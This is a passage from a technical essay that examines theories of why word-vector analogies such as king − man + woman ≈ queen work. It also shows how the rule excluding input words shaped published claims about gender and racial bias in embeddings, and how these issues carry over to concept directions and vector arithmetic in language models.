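The swapped vectors don't meet this condition. Suppose that, compared with chance, "Paris" occurs 20 times as often near "Frenchman" and twice as often near "Spaniard". The two words' dot products with the output vector of "Paris" should then differ by log 10, about 2.3, and the swap makes each dot product wrong by that amount. Swapping the two words' output vectors as well wouldn't help, because the output vector of "Paris" would stay the same. The swapped vectors would meet the condition only if both words had the same PMI with every context word.

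Schluter's argument therefore shows that a good score on word similarity doesn't guarantee analogies, but it doesn't show that any assignment of vectors to words would fit the training text equally well. Whether the offsets match depends on the text. If the contexts of "Frenchman" differ from those of "French" in the same way that the contexts of "Spaniard" differ from those of "Spanish", vectors that fit the text will reflect this in their offsets.

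A good fit still doesn't determine the vectors completely. Stretching all input vectors tenfold along one direction and shrinking all output vectors tenfold along the same direction leaves every dot product unchanged. Equal offsets remain equal, but the cosine between unequal offsets can change, so the fit alone doesn't determine a cosine such as 0.3.

### Equal ratios for every context word

If the vectors fit exactly, the dot product of king − queen with u(c) is PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c), which equals the logarithm of p(c | king) / p(c | queen). Pennington and colleagues had guessed that an analogy holds when such ratios agree:

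p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves this for skip-gram. If the ratios agree for every context word c, the two offsets have the same dot product with every output vector. If the output vectors also span the space, the offsets must be identical. Conversely, identical offsets imply equal ratios.

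This argument depends on the word vectors fitting the co-occurrence statistics exactly. Vectors with a few hundred entries per word can't do that, because a vocabulary of 68,430 words has about 4.7 billion combinations of word and context word.

The ratios are unlikely to be exactly equal either. *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) gives examples in which both ratios should be near 1 for "walks" or "food", above 1 for "he" or "Henry", and below 1 for "she" or "Elizabeth". But Henry and Elizabeth are also the names of English monarchs, so they probably separate "king" from "queen" much more sharply than "man" from "woman". Mentions of the band Queen distort the ratios further.

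### A condition on the pairs alone

The main theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues replaces the ratios with a quantity calculated from two words at a time:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

Under the theorem's assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as their csPMI rises. A relation then has identical offsets exactly when three conditions hold: all its pairs have the same csPMI; for any two pairs, the csPMI of the two first words equals that of the two second words; and the vectors of those four words lie in one plane.

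Besides an exact fit, the theorem assumes that every word is equally likely to occur near itself and that each word's output vector is a scaled copy of its input vector. Allen and Hospedales reject the simpler assumption that the two vectors are equal, because the table of PMI values would then have no negative eigenvalues, and the tables for typical corpora have some. The same objection applies to scaled copies.

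The conditions are also not quite sufficient for parallel offsets. For example, one pair could run from (0, 0) to (3, 3) and another from (1, 3) to (4, 0). The offsets are equally long, the first words are as far apart as the second words, and all four points lie in a plane, but the offsets, (3, 3) and (3, −3), are perpendicular. The proof about ratios doesn't have this problem.

In Wikipedia data, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI was 0.50, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. Across the 14 Google relations, accuracy tended to be lower when csPMI varied more between word pairs (correlation −0.70). But equal csPMI implies only that offsets have equal length, so this result gives little information about their directions. The male–female relation had the sixth-highest accuracy, 83.6%, despite having the fifth-highest variance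 in csPMI.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that analogies work despite an imperfect fit because the fit is better for frequent word pairs. Countries and capitals in the common-capitals relation have a median of about 3,400 co-occurrences, and accuracy on those questions is 95.4%. For countries and currencies, the median is 19 and accuracy is 9.2%. Closeness could also explain this contrast, since by the researchers' own formula, words that often occur together tend to have nearby vectors. They also describe the usual search as excluding the input words, which favours near neighbours.

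### How noise could average out

Arora and colleagues try to explain why the arithmetic works even though the vectors fit the co-occurrence statistics poorly. When they trained vectors to match pointwise mutual information (PMI), the average error was 17%. The analogy formula involves six dot products, and the best and second-best answers typically differ by less than that error.

Arora and colleagues model a text as generated by a topic vector that drifts slowly through the space. At each step, a word w appears with probability proportional to exp(topic · v(w)), where v(w) is the word's vector. If the word vectors are spread evenly over all directions, the PMI of two words is approximately their dot product divided by the number of entries in each vector. They then assume that word pairs sharing a relation have the same co-occurrence ratios except for noise, which may be large and may differ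 for every pair and context word.

Each context word supplies one noisy equation for the offset. Because their Wikipedia vocabulary gives 68,430 equations for only 300 unknowns, the entries of the vector, much of the noise cancels out. They prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of about the square root of d/n, where d is the number of entries and n the number of words. For these figures the factor is about 1/15, apart from a constant. Each pair's offset is therefore a step common to the relation plus a small remainder specific to that pair.

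The argument depends on the noise having no pattern that the word vectors can fit. Chance variation in the counts may well meet this condition, but a real difference in meaning doesn't, because it affects related context words together. If "queen" occurs too often near "album", it probably also occurs too often near "guitar" and "concert". These context words have similar vectors, so their equations produce the same extra component instead of cancelling each other out. The theory can explain why random errors don't ruin the offsets, but it gives no reason to expect the peculiarities of "queen" to disappear.

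### The paraphrase explanation and its test

Allen and Hospedales do without the topic model and the evenly spread vectors. They say that "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words around "king" are distributed like the words around places where "man" and "royal" occur together. For the king question, the two sets to compare are "queen" with "man" and "king" with "woman". Their formula is

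queen = king − man + woman + f(e)

where e is a list with one error for each context word c, and f is the map that turns a list of PMI values into a word vector. Each error is

e(c) = ρ + σ(woman, king) − σ(queen, man) − τ(woman, king) + τ(queen, man)

with the parts

- ρ = log(p(c | queen, man) / p(c | woman, king)), the paraphrase error
- σ(x, y) = log(p(x, y | c) / (p(x | c) × p(y | c))), the dependence between x and y near the context word c
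- τ(x, y) = log(p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))), their dependence overall

The explanation holds only if the paraphrase error is small and the dependence terms roughly cancel. It also requires f to preserve sums, which Allen and Hospedales assume for word2vec but don't prove.

For the PMI values themselves, the equation holds for any four words, however unrelated, because the errors are defined to make up the difference. The theory therefore has to show that they are small for real analogies. Writing out the sum also shows that all the probabilities of two input words occurring together cancel, which leaves

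e(c) = log(p(c | queen) × p(c | man) / (p(c | king) × p(c | woman)))

This is 0 exactly when the ratios of Pennington and colleagues are equal. The paraphrase theory requires the same condition as the other two, but it splits any deviation from it into parts that depend on three words occurring together. Skip-gram does not count these three-word co-occurrences.

Fournier and Dunbar measured those parts in a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, using vectors trained on the same text. The assumption about f held moderately well. A linear map from PMI values produced vectors whose entries correlated with the real ones at 0.64 on average, and at 0.83 for "king". But only 16% of the word sets needed for BATS, such as "king" with "woman", occurred together within a five-word window. The error terms are undefined for the rest, although the vectors did about as well on BATS as expected.

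For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how closely they paraphrased the first set. If paraphrasing explained the analogies, the correct pair should have ranked near the top. Its average rank was about 12 million for male–female questions, and none of the 30 relations they report had an average better than 700,000. They conclude that paraphrases don't explain success on the analogy test.

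Counts of three words together are sparse in a corpus of this size, which probably makes the ranks worse than they would be in a larger one. However, the vectors came from the same small corpus, so paraphrases that the text hardly contains can't explain their analogies. This is strong evidence against the paraphrase explanation but weaker evidence against the ratio condition, because the dependence terms can offset a large paraphrase error, and Fournier and Dunbar don't compare the total error with that of mismatched pairs.

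### Words as combinations of attributes

The theories so far assume that the ratios agree, at least roughly. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why they might. In its model, a word is a list of d attributes, such as royal/not royal and female/male, each with the value +1 or −1. Every combination of values is a word, so there are 2^d words. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, attribute k has a strength s_k, and it multiplies the chance rate at which two words occur together by 1 + s_k if they share its value and by 1 − s_k if they don't.

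If "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, all the other factors cancel in the ratio of their probabilities near a third word. The ratio then depends only on the third word's gender, so "man" and "woman" give the same ratio. The argument therefore assumes that attributes are independent and that the words in each pair differ in only one attribute.

To build vectors, Korchinski and colleagues take the table M, whose entries are p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)), or its logarithm, the PMI table. They keep its K leading eigenvectors, the patterns across the vocabulary that account for most of the table. Each eigenvector supplies one entry of every word's vector. With four words and two attributes of equal frequency, M has these eigenvectors:

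| Pattern | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 × s_1 |
| Gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 × s_2 |
| Royalty × gender | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 × s_1 × s_2 |

If royalty is the stronger attribute, keeping two patterns gives "king" and "queen" the same vector. Keeping three separates them and makes king − man + woman exactly equal to "queen". Adding the fourth breaks this equality, because its entry for "queen" is 1 while the arithmetic gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. Each pattern is scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the size of the error depends on the strengths of the two attributes. By ordinary distance, king − man + woman is nearest to "queen" only if both strengths are below one third. If royalty's strength is above one third, "king" is nearer than "queen".

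Taking logarithms removes the product pattern, because the logarithm of a product is a sum with one term per attribute. The PMI table then contains only the constant and the d attributes, and the equation holds exactly at any strength. In simulations with eight attributes, vectors from the PMI table gave the correct answer to every question once K reached 8. With vectors from Wikipedia counts, the PMI table also gave higher accuracy than M, and its accuracy levelled off as K grew. Korchinski and colleagues credit Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese with observing earlier that the leading eigenvectors already separate aspects of meaning.

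They also use the eigenvalues to criticise Arora and colleagues. If word vectors were spread perfectly evenly, the main eigenvalues of the PMI table would all be equal, but in Wikipedia they vary widely. The noise theorem requires only that no direction is used far less than average. In the vectors of Arora and colleagues, the least-used direction had about a third of the average strength, so the objection is stronger against the topic model than against the theorem.

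The result doesn't require a language with a word for every combination of attributes, which would be unrealistic. Korchinski and colleagues deleted about 85% of the 4,096 words in a model with 12 attributes and added noise to the remaining counts, and accuracy stayed high as long as K was at least 12. They also analyse a version in which an attribute can be neutral, which suits gender better because most words have no gender. In that version, the contrast between male and female words still has its own eigenvector.

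### Scoring, and removing the pairs

Korchinski and colleagues define accuracy by finding the word nearest to the vector sum, by ordinary distance, in the whole vocabulary. They don't mention excluding the input words, so if their program follows the formula, it can return one of them as the answer. This makes no difference in the noiseless PMI model, where the sum coincides with the correct answer. It could make a large difference for Wikipedia, so those scores shouldn't be compared with standard ones unless we know how the program treats input words.

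The model also accounts for a surprising result that Korchinski and colleagues cite from Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020). That team removed the sentences containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress", and the analogies persisted. Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on the table instead of the text. They set the entries for each relation's pairs to zero, one relation at a time, and accuracy on Wikipedia data fell very little.

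With eight attributes, the table has 65,536 entries, and removing every male–female pair changes only 256 of them. This change can shift the eigenvalues by an amount on the order of 16, while the eigenvalues are on the order of 256, and the gap widens as attributes are added. "Queen" gets its gender from occurring near "she", "her" and many other female words, so it doesn't need to occur near "king". This is good evidence that the regularity doesn't come from partners appearing side by side. Partners could still be close in the space, because words with similar contexts have similar vectors even if they never occur together.

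### Exact steps or a shared part

| Theory | What carries the argument | Predicted offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Exact fit and equal ratios | Identical |
| Arora and colleagues | Ratios equal except for noise without a pattern | A common step plus a small remainder |
| Allen and Hospedales | Small paraphrase error and cancelling dependence | Identical except for errors of unspecified size |
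| Korchinski and colleagues | Independent attributes, with partners differing in one | Identical, or nearly so with noise |

None of these theories predicts the measured offsets, which have an average cosine of about 0.3 for inflection and 0.2 for world knowledge. The attribute model comes closest if partners may differ in more than one attribute, a change that Korchinski and colleagues don't make. Suppose all attributes are equally strong, and each pair differs in gender and in two further attributes that no other pair differs in. The gender step then makes up one third of each offset's squared length, so the cosine between any two offsets is 1/3, or 1/5 if there are four further attributes.

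In such a space, gender would have one exact direction, and the offset between the words in every male–female pair would include the same step along it. The cosines between these offsets would still fall short of the 0.5 needed to pass the unconstrained search.

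## How the exclusion rule affected claims about gender bias

When the offset method is allowed to return its input words, it usually returns the starting word. The answer "king" is wrong for man : woman :: king : ?, but "doctor" is arguably right for man : woman :: doctor : ?, since a woman who practises medicine is a doctor. The standard software can't return "doctor" because it excludes the input words, yet researchers cited the words it returned instead as evidence that embeddings contain gender stereotypes.

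### The doctor question

"Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" sounds like bias because it suggests that "nurse" scored higher than "doctor". But the exclusion rule removes "doctor" from the possible answers because it appears in the question, so even perfectly unbiased vectors would yield some other word. Nissim and colleagues argue that if "doctor" is the unbiased answer, nobody should ask the question under this rule, or at least not blame the vectors for the result. The rule causes no problem for he : she :: actor : ?, because the expected answer, "actress", is a different word.

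They put three well-known questions to the GoogleNews vectors. The offset method and 3CosMul gave the same answers:

| Question | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : woman :: doctor : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : she :: doctor : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : woman :: computer programmer : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Even with the exclusion rule in place, the top answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is "gynecologist", not the "nurse" of the well-known analogy. "Nurse" comes first only when the query uses "he" and "she" instead of "man" and "woman".

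The right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, though. The search returns the starting word for most questions of any kind, so it would probably return "doctor" from biased vectors too.

The words further down the list are more informative. In a preprint of their paper, Nissim and colleagues give the ten best answers with the inputs allowed. Adding woman − man to "doctor" gives "doctor", "gynecologist", "nurse", "doctors" and "physician" as the first five. Subtracting it gives "doctor", "physician", "doctors", "surgeon" and "dentist", and "nurse" isn't in the top ten. Each word's similarity to "doctor" is the same in both calculations, so the order of "nurse" and "physician" can only change if "nurse" is more closely associated with "woman", relative to "man", than "physician" is. The exclusion rule doesn't affect this gender association because neither word is an input.

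The meaning of the association is less clear. Four of the ten answers in the female direction ("gynecologist", "obstetrician", "ob gyn" and "midwife") name professionals whose patients are women. Nissim and colleagues point out that the question doesn't specify whether the relation concerns the professional or the patient. The unconstrained search returns "veterinarian" for man : dog :: doctor : ?, where the dog is the patient rather than the professional.

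### Where "homemaker" came from

The computer programmer example comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which also used the GoogleNews vectors. The paper's introduction gives the example as an approximate equation, man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker, and attributes it to the same arithmetic that produces "queen".

Most of the paper's other analogies come from a different formula, which searches for pairs of words. That formula can't have produced the title example, because Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it only to the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. From those 50,000 they also removed long entries and any with capitals, digits or punctuation, leaving 26,377. "Computer programmer" is absent from their full list of generated pairs, and Nissim and colleagues state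 that the title example came from the offset method. The example therefore depends on the exclusion rule, because "homemaker" comes second to "computer programmer" when the input words are allowed as answers.

For vectors of length one, second place for "homemaker" means that adding woman − man moves "computer programmer" less than halfway to "homemaker", which is hard to reconcile with an approximate equality. Still, "homemaker" ranked above every other permitted word, probably in part because it leans so strongly female. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the direction she − he, it was the most female. The example is therefore better evidence about "homemaker" than about "computer programmer", and few people would have doubted that newspapers associate homemakers with women.

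Bolukbasi and colleagues state and explain the rule in their appendix, but someone who read only the title or introduction wouldn't know about it.

The rule also affects an example of successful debiasing. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" proposed hard debiasing, which removes the gender component from words that should be neutral and makes them equally similar to "he" and "she". Before debiasing, he : she :: doctor : ? gave "nurse", and afterwards it gave "physician". A neutral word's similarities to "he" and "she" now cancel in the offset method's score, leaving only its similarity to "doctor". "Physician" would then score highest among the permitted neutral words because it is the nearest to "doctor". The change from "nurse" is real, but without the rule "doctor" itself would outscore every other neutral word.

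Researchers have continued to cite the homemaker example since it was criticized. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) repeat it in the introduction to *Lipstick on a Pig*, although they have a low opinion of such analogies, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, a 2021 thesis, cites it as an instance of human-like bias.

### Searching for pairs within a distance limit

The pair formula takes only an example pair, such as "she" and "he", and scores every pair of words x and y in the vocabulary:

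S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if the length of x − y is at most δ, and 0 otherwise

This is the PairDirection score with a distance limit, δ. Bolukbasi and colleagues set δ to 1, which requires unit-length vectors x and y to have a cosine of at least 0.5. They found that without a limit, the best partner for the vast majority of words was "her", the same weakness that makes PairDirection fail most ordinary analogy questions. They also tried choosing the pairs whose offset was closest to she − he in ordinary distance. Most of the resulting pairs, such as petite : diminutive and seventh : sixth, had little to do with gender.

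Nissim and colleagues consider the formula less open to subjective choices because the researcher doesn't supply "doctor" or any other loaded word. Ten US crowd workers judged each of the formula's top 150 pairs. At least five workers called the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen : king, and stereotyped in 29, such as sewing : carpentry. After hard debiasing, the stereotyped share fell from 19% to 6%.

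The formula has a kind of exclusion rule built in. A pair such as doctor : doctor can never appear on the list, because the difference between a word and itself has no direction. The formula picks the word pairs whose difference is closest in direction to she − he, so the 19% of them rated as stereotyped is weak evidence of how many ordinary words carry a stereotype. The rating instructions also gave doctor : man :: nurse : woman as an example of a stereotype, which may have influenced the workers' rating of nurse : surgeon (nine of the ten called it stereotyped). The nurse : doctor pair isn't on the list because the formula reports each female-side word only once, and it matched "nurse" with "surgeon" and "midwife" with "doctor".

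The settings matter a good deal as well. Nissim and colleagues fixed "doctor" as one word of the pair, used "man" and "woman" as the example, and varied the distance limit and the vocabulary:

| Distance limit δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
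| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

With the original settings (50,000 words and a limit of 1.0), the answer is "midwife". "Gynecologist" would have been the answer, but it ranks 51,839th by frequency and just misses the cutoff. Bolukbasi and colleagues give no reason for that cutoff. A tighter limit gives the neutral "doctors", and a looser one gives "woman", which isn't an occupation. Researchers can't tune the limit for accuracy because the question has no agreed correct answer.

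Some answers are more stable. For he : she :: doctor : ?, the formula gives "nurse" with or without the vocabulary cutoff. When the vocabulary includes the phrase "computer programmer", the formula gives "schoolteacher" for it. It never gives "homemaker".

In their preprint, Nissim and colleagues mistakenly criticize the limit for excluding words too close to the starting word. They say this is why she : he :: lovely : ? skips "magnificent" and returns "brilliant", which the offset method ranks only tenth. The formula actually excludes distant words. "Magnificent" more likely lost to "brilliant" because its difference from "lovely" is less closely aligned with the gender offset. The published version describes the limit correctly.

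### Which answers get reported

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the debiasing method to race and religion in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. They trained five sets of word2vec vectors on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States and kept only analogies that appeared in all five. They then reversed each analogy and dropped it if the original word wasn't among the ten best answers. They printed a small selection of the remaining analogies.

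The paper by Manzini and colleagues exists in three versions with different examples. Nissim and colleagues found that Manzini and colleagues had accidentally run the query backwards in the first version. They reported that black is to criminal as caucasian is to police, but the search had found that caucasian is to criminal as black is to police. Manzini and colleagues confirmed the error and corrected it in the later versions. The second version pairs "criminal" with "lawful" instead of "police", though the title still has "police".

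Nissim and colleagues then looked up the reported words in the same five sets of vectors, using the offset method with the inputs allowed. It was unclear which method Manzini and colleagues had used, but this one came closest to reproducing their results. In the second version, the six reported words had average positions between 1.6 and 9.2. Five of them ranked behind the starting word, as expected under the exclusion rule. Three had an average position of 5 or lower on the list, so Manzini and colleagues had passed over higher-ranking words that were not inputs.

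The third version was much harder to reproduce. Two of its six words had average positions of 3.0 and 8.8, but the other four were outside the top ten:

| Question | Reported word | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| muslim : christian :: uneducated : ? | intellectually | 16.6 |
| caucasian : asian :: hillbilly : ? | suburban | 60.6 |
| black : caucasian :: homeless : ? | servicemen | 211.6 |
| christian : muslim :: familial : ? | warzone | 7,172 |

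A word ranked 7,172nd can't reasonably count as the answer to an analogy query. Nissim and colleagues also object to queries that start from an insult, such as jew : muslim :: greedy : ?, because it is unclear what an unbiased answer would be. They ask researchers who report a word from further down the list to include every word ranked above it.

One example from the second version is stronger than the criticism suggests. For jew : muslim :: journalist : ?, "terrorist" had an average position of 1.6 and ranked first in the combined list, ahead of the starting word "journalist". The exclusion rule can't explain that result, whereas in the king query "queen" ranks first only when the rule excludes "king". The example is still one of an unknown number of queries that the researchers tried.

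By then the examples had reached a wide audience. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, showed analogies from the second version in his opening speech at its 2019 conference. Nissim and colleagues thank Manzini and two members of the Bolukbasi team, Kai-Wei Chang and Adam Kalai, for exchanging ideas with them.

### Evidence that needs no analogy search

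Nissim and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that embeddings contain human biases, but they worry that sensational analogies exaggerate some biases and hide others. Comparing word similarities directly gives better evidence, because it requires no search for the closest word and so no rule excluding the input words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had some of this evidence. The positions of occupations along she − he had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were, and of 0.81 with the positions in a separately trained set of GloVe vectors. But the effect is small for a typical occupation. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random directions in 300 dimensions.

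Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) developed the Word Embedding Association Test. As Gonen and Goldberg describe it, the test compares two sets of target words, such as career and family words, with two sets of attribute words, such as male and female names. It measures how much more similar one target set is to the male names and the other to the female names, then shuffles the target words between the sets to see how often chance gives an equally large difference. Caliskan and colleagues found that male names were more closely associated with careers and female names with family, and, in a separate test, that words for males were more closely associated with science and words for females with the arts. They also found that the gender associations of occupation words correlated with the shares of men and women in those jobs. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word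 Embeddings* (2019) quotes their conclusion that "text corpora contain recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", but notes that researchers have begun to test how much such scores depend on the choice of words.

Gonen and Goldberg reran three of these tests on the GoogleNews vectors after hard debiasing, using names to represent gender, and the associations remained. For arts against mathematics, the probability of an equally large difference by chance was 0.00016, or about two of the 12,870 ways to divide the 16 target words into equal sets. For arts against science it was 0.047, which is much weaker evidence.

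Gonen and Goldberg's best-known experiment uses no names. They removed words that are gendered by definition, took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning of the rest, and had a clustering program sort the vectors into two groups without gender information. The groups matched the words' original lean with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. The first figure is high partly because the words were chosen from opposite ends of one direction. The second is stronger evidence that bias remained, because debiasing had removed that direction. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words also predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

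These words are extreme cases, and some of the differences between them reflect topic. The most female-leaning include "bra" and "breastfeeding", which aren't gender-neutral, and the most male-leaning include "rookie" and "training camp", which come from sports reporting. The result therefore shows that words with similar associations stay together after debiasing, but not how strongly gender affects an average word. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

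Gonen and Goldberg call stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and say the danger lies in these groupings. A program that sorts job applications could learn from past decisions to favour words typical of men's CVs, and extend that preference to similar words, without using "he", "she" or an analogy.

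## Which of these problems carry over to concept directions in language models

A language model also has one fixed vector for each word, and researchers use the differences between those vectors to find directions for gender, tense or language. Only some of the analogy test's faults also affect this work.

### Output vectors as word embeddings

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It turns the text x into a single context vector λ(x) and has a fixed output vector γ(y) for each token y. It computes the probability of y from λ(x) · γ(y) with the same formula as skip-gram. The output vectors play the same role in both, but skip-gram's other vector stands for one word, while λ(x) is computed from the whole text through many layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word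 Co-occurrence* (2026) directly compares the output vectors of Google's Gemma model with word2vec-style vectors built from a table of co-occurrences.

The vectors also encode things that have little to do with meaning. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits the vectors that a language model assigns to incoming tokens into components. "King" and "queen" share a component that the paper labels "Royal", and "queen" is strong on another labelled "Woman, Female". "Queen" also has a component for the letter Q, and "king" has one for K. The labels are only working descriptions, but they suggest that the offset from "king" to "queen" includes a change in spelling as well as gender.

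### A direction defined by word pairs

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. Word pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" are meant to differ only in gender. The concept has a direction g if every pair's offset, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), is a positive multiple of g. The offsets must therefore be parallel, but they can differ in length.

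The definition has a practical consequence. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum over the vocabulary, so

log(P(queen | x) / P(king | x)) = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

This holds for any two tokens. If the offsets are parallel, the same number, λ(x) · g, scaled by a positive factor for each pair, determines both the choice between "king" and "queen" and the choice between "man" and "woman".

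Many concepts have no such pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example, and adds that one pair can correspond to several concepts at once. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly notes that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has no natural opposite.

Measuring how parallel the offsets are raises another difficulty, because training doesn't fix the angles between output vectors any more than it does in skip-gram. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with

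⟨v, w⟩ = v · C⁻¹w

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how widely the vocabulary spreads in each direction. In effect, they stretch and squeeze the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions, and then take the ordinary dot product. Their reason is that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be at right angles. They assume that learning whether a random word is French or English reveals little about its gender.

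Park and colleagues acknowledge that other inner products also meet this requirement and that they have no principle for choosing among them. The choice can make partly parallel offsets, like those in word embeddings, look better or worse.

Most of their concept directions are nearly perpendicular under this inner product, but this is weak evidence because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the same objection to similar results on categories and hierarchies of concepts, and calls them trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The directions that aren't perpendicular are more informative, but some of their overlap follows from how the directions are defined. The step from "adding" to "added" is the step from "add" to "added" minus the step from "add" to "adding",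 so the three can't all be at right angles.

### The comparison with random pairs

Park and colleagues tested their definition on LLaMA-2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 entries per vector. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals, four language pairs and male–female. BATS supplied most of the word pairs, but both words had to be single tokens, which cut the male–female relation from 50 pairs to 11. For example, "princess" is unusable because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess".

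For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and scaled the average to length one. They then measured the tested pair's projection, which is how far its offset extends in that direction. Leaving out the tested pair matters with so few pairs, because eleven offsets at right angles to each other would each have a cosine of 0.30 with an average that included them.

The true pairs had substantially larger projections than the comparison group for 26 of the 27 concepts, including male–female. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as a bus and its seats.

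The 100,000 random word pairs used for comparison are a very weak baseline. The inner product gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random words has a variance of 2. The projections of random pairs onto any direction, even a meaningless one, therefore average zero with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A random offset has a typical length of about 90 (the square root of 2 × 4,096). An offset of that length would be two standard deviations above the random average if its cosine with the tested direction were only 0.03.

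Park and colleagues plot projections instead of cosines, so it is hard to judge how closely the pairs agree. The scale of their male–female plot ends below 30. If the male–female offsets are about as long as random ones, no offset has a cosine above one third with the average of the others. The offsets of matched words are probably somewhat shorter, which would raise that limit.

Random pairs also can't separate correct matching from a gap between two classes of words. Shuffled pairs can, but not if we compare only average projections. Suppose the positions of four words along the gender direction are −2 for "man", −1 for "king", 1 for "woman" and 2 for "queen". The matched pairs, man : woman and king : queen, both have a projection of 3. The mismatched pairs, man : queen and king : woman, have projections of 4 and 2, so their average is also 3.

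This is true of any fixed direction, since re-pairing the words doesn't change their average offset. Adding shuffled pairs to the plots would therefore change the average only slightly, because some pairs are left out. The cosines between offsets can differ after shuffling, since they also depend on everything else that separates the two words in each pair.

The step from a thing to its colour passes the test with 21 pairs such as ant : black, which suggests that a difference between two classes of words is enough to pass. An ant and the colour black differ in more than one respect, but colour words form a class, and that alone would give the offsets a common part. Differences between classes also appear in the internal states of language models. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) plots the states of six models on tasks such as naming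 capitals and antonyms, and finds that question words and answer words form separate clusters.

### Vector arithmetic inside language models

Other researchers have run the arithmetic on a model's internal states, often without the exclusion rule.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found an early example of vector arithmetic in the 24-layer GPT2-Medium. When the model has to name the capital of Poland, the top candidate in its intermediate state is at first "Poland". A component of a later layer then adds a vector to the state, which makes "Warsaw" the top candidate. They also gave the model nonsense text that repeated "table mug free China" and replaced the outputs of the same kind of component in the last layers with this vector. This often raised the ranking of "Beijing", although nothing in the text called for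 a capital.

Their search covers the whole vocabulary and can return the input word. The right answer came first in 21.3% of cases for capitals, 53.5% for capital letters (brown : Brown) and 7.8% for past tenses. Adding the vector raised the capital's average rank to about third, from about tenth in an unmodified run that serves as the no-offset baseline. The vector had no real effect for 37% of the capitals, and in those cases the input word usually stayed on top, as "king" does in the unconstrained search.

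The unmodified run doesn't separate the effect of adding the vector from the effect of removing what it replaced. For capital letters, Merullo and colleagues separated the two by also testing the model with the components of the last layers removed. In that state it capitalised 4.5% of colour words correctly, compared with 41% when intact. Adding the vector in place of those components raised this to 29.5%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%, which is good evidence that the vector's direction matters. All of this applies only to relations in which each word has one answer, since the pattern of processing disappeared for relations such as countries and their languages.

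Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the offset method on LLaMA-2 using the Google set's word pairs. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for place names, and took the model's internal state at that word. The method does only moderately well on these raw states, and they suspected that unrelated information, such as spelling, was interfering. To filter it out, they used the weights of 80 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. An earlier study had selected these heads because they copy word meanings. In the filtered states, Athens − Greece + China gives "Beijing".

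Accuracy rose from 47% with the raw states to 80% with the filtered ones. The search allows the input words as answers, and Feucht and colleagues report that wrong answers are often input words. However, the search covers only the words in the task, which is at most 46 words for the 23 male–female pairs in the Google set. These don't include "monarch", the closest permitted rival to "queen" in the GoogleNews vectors.

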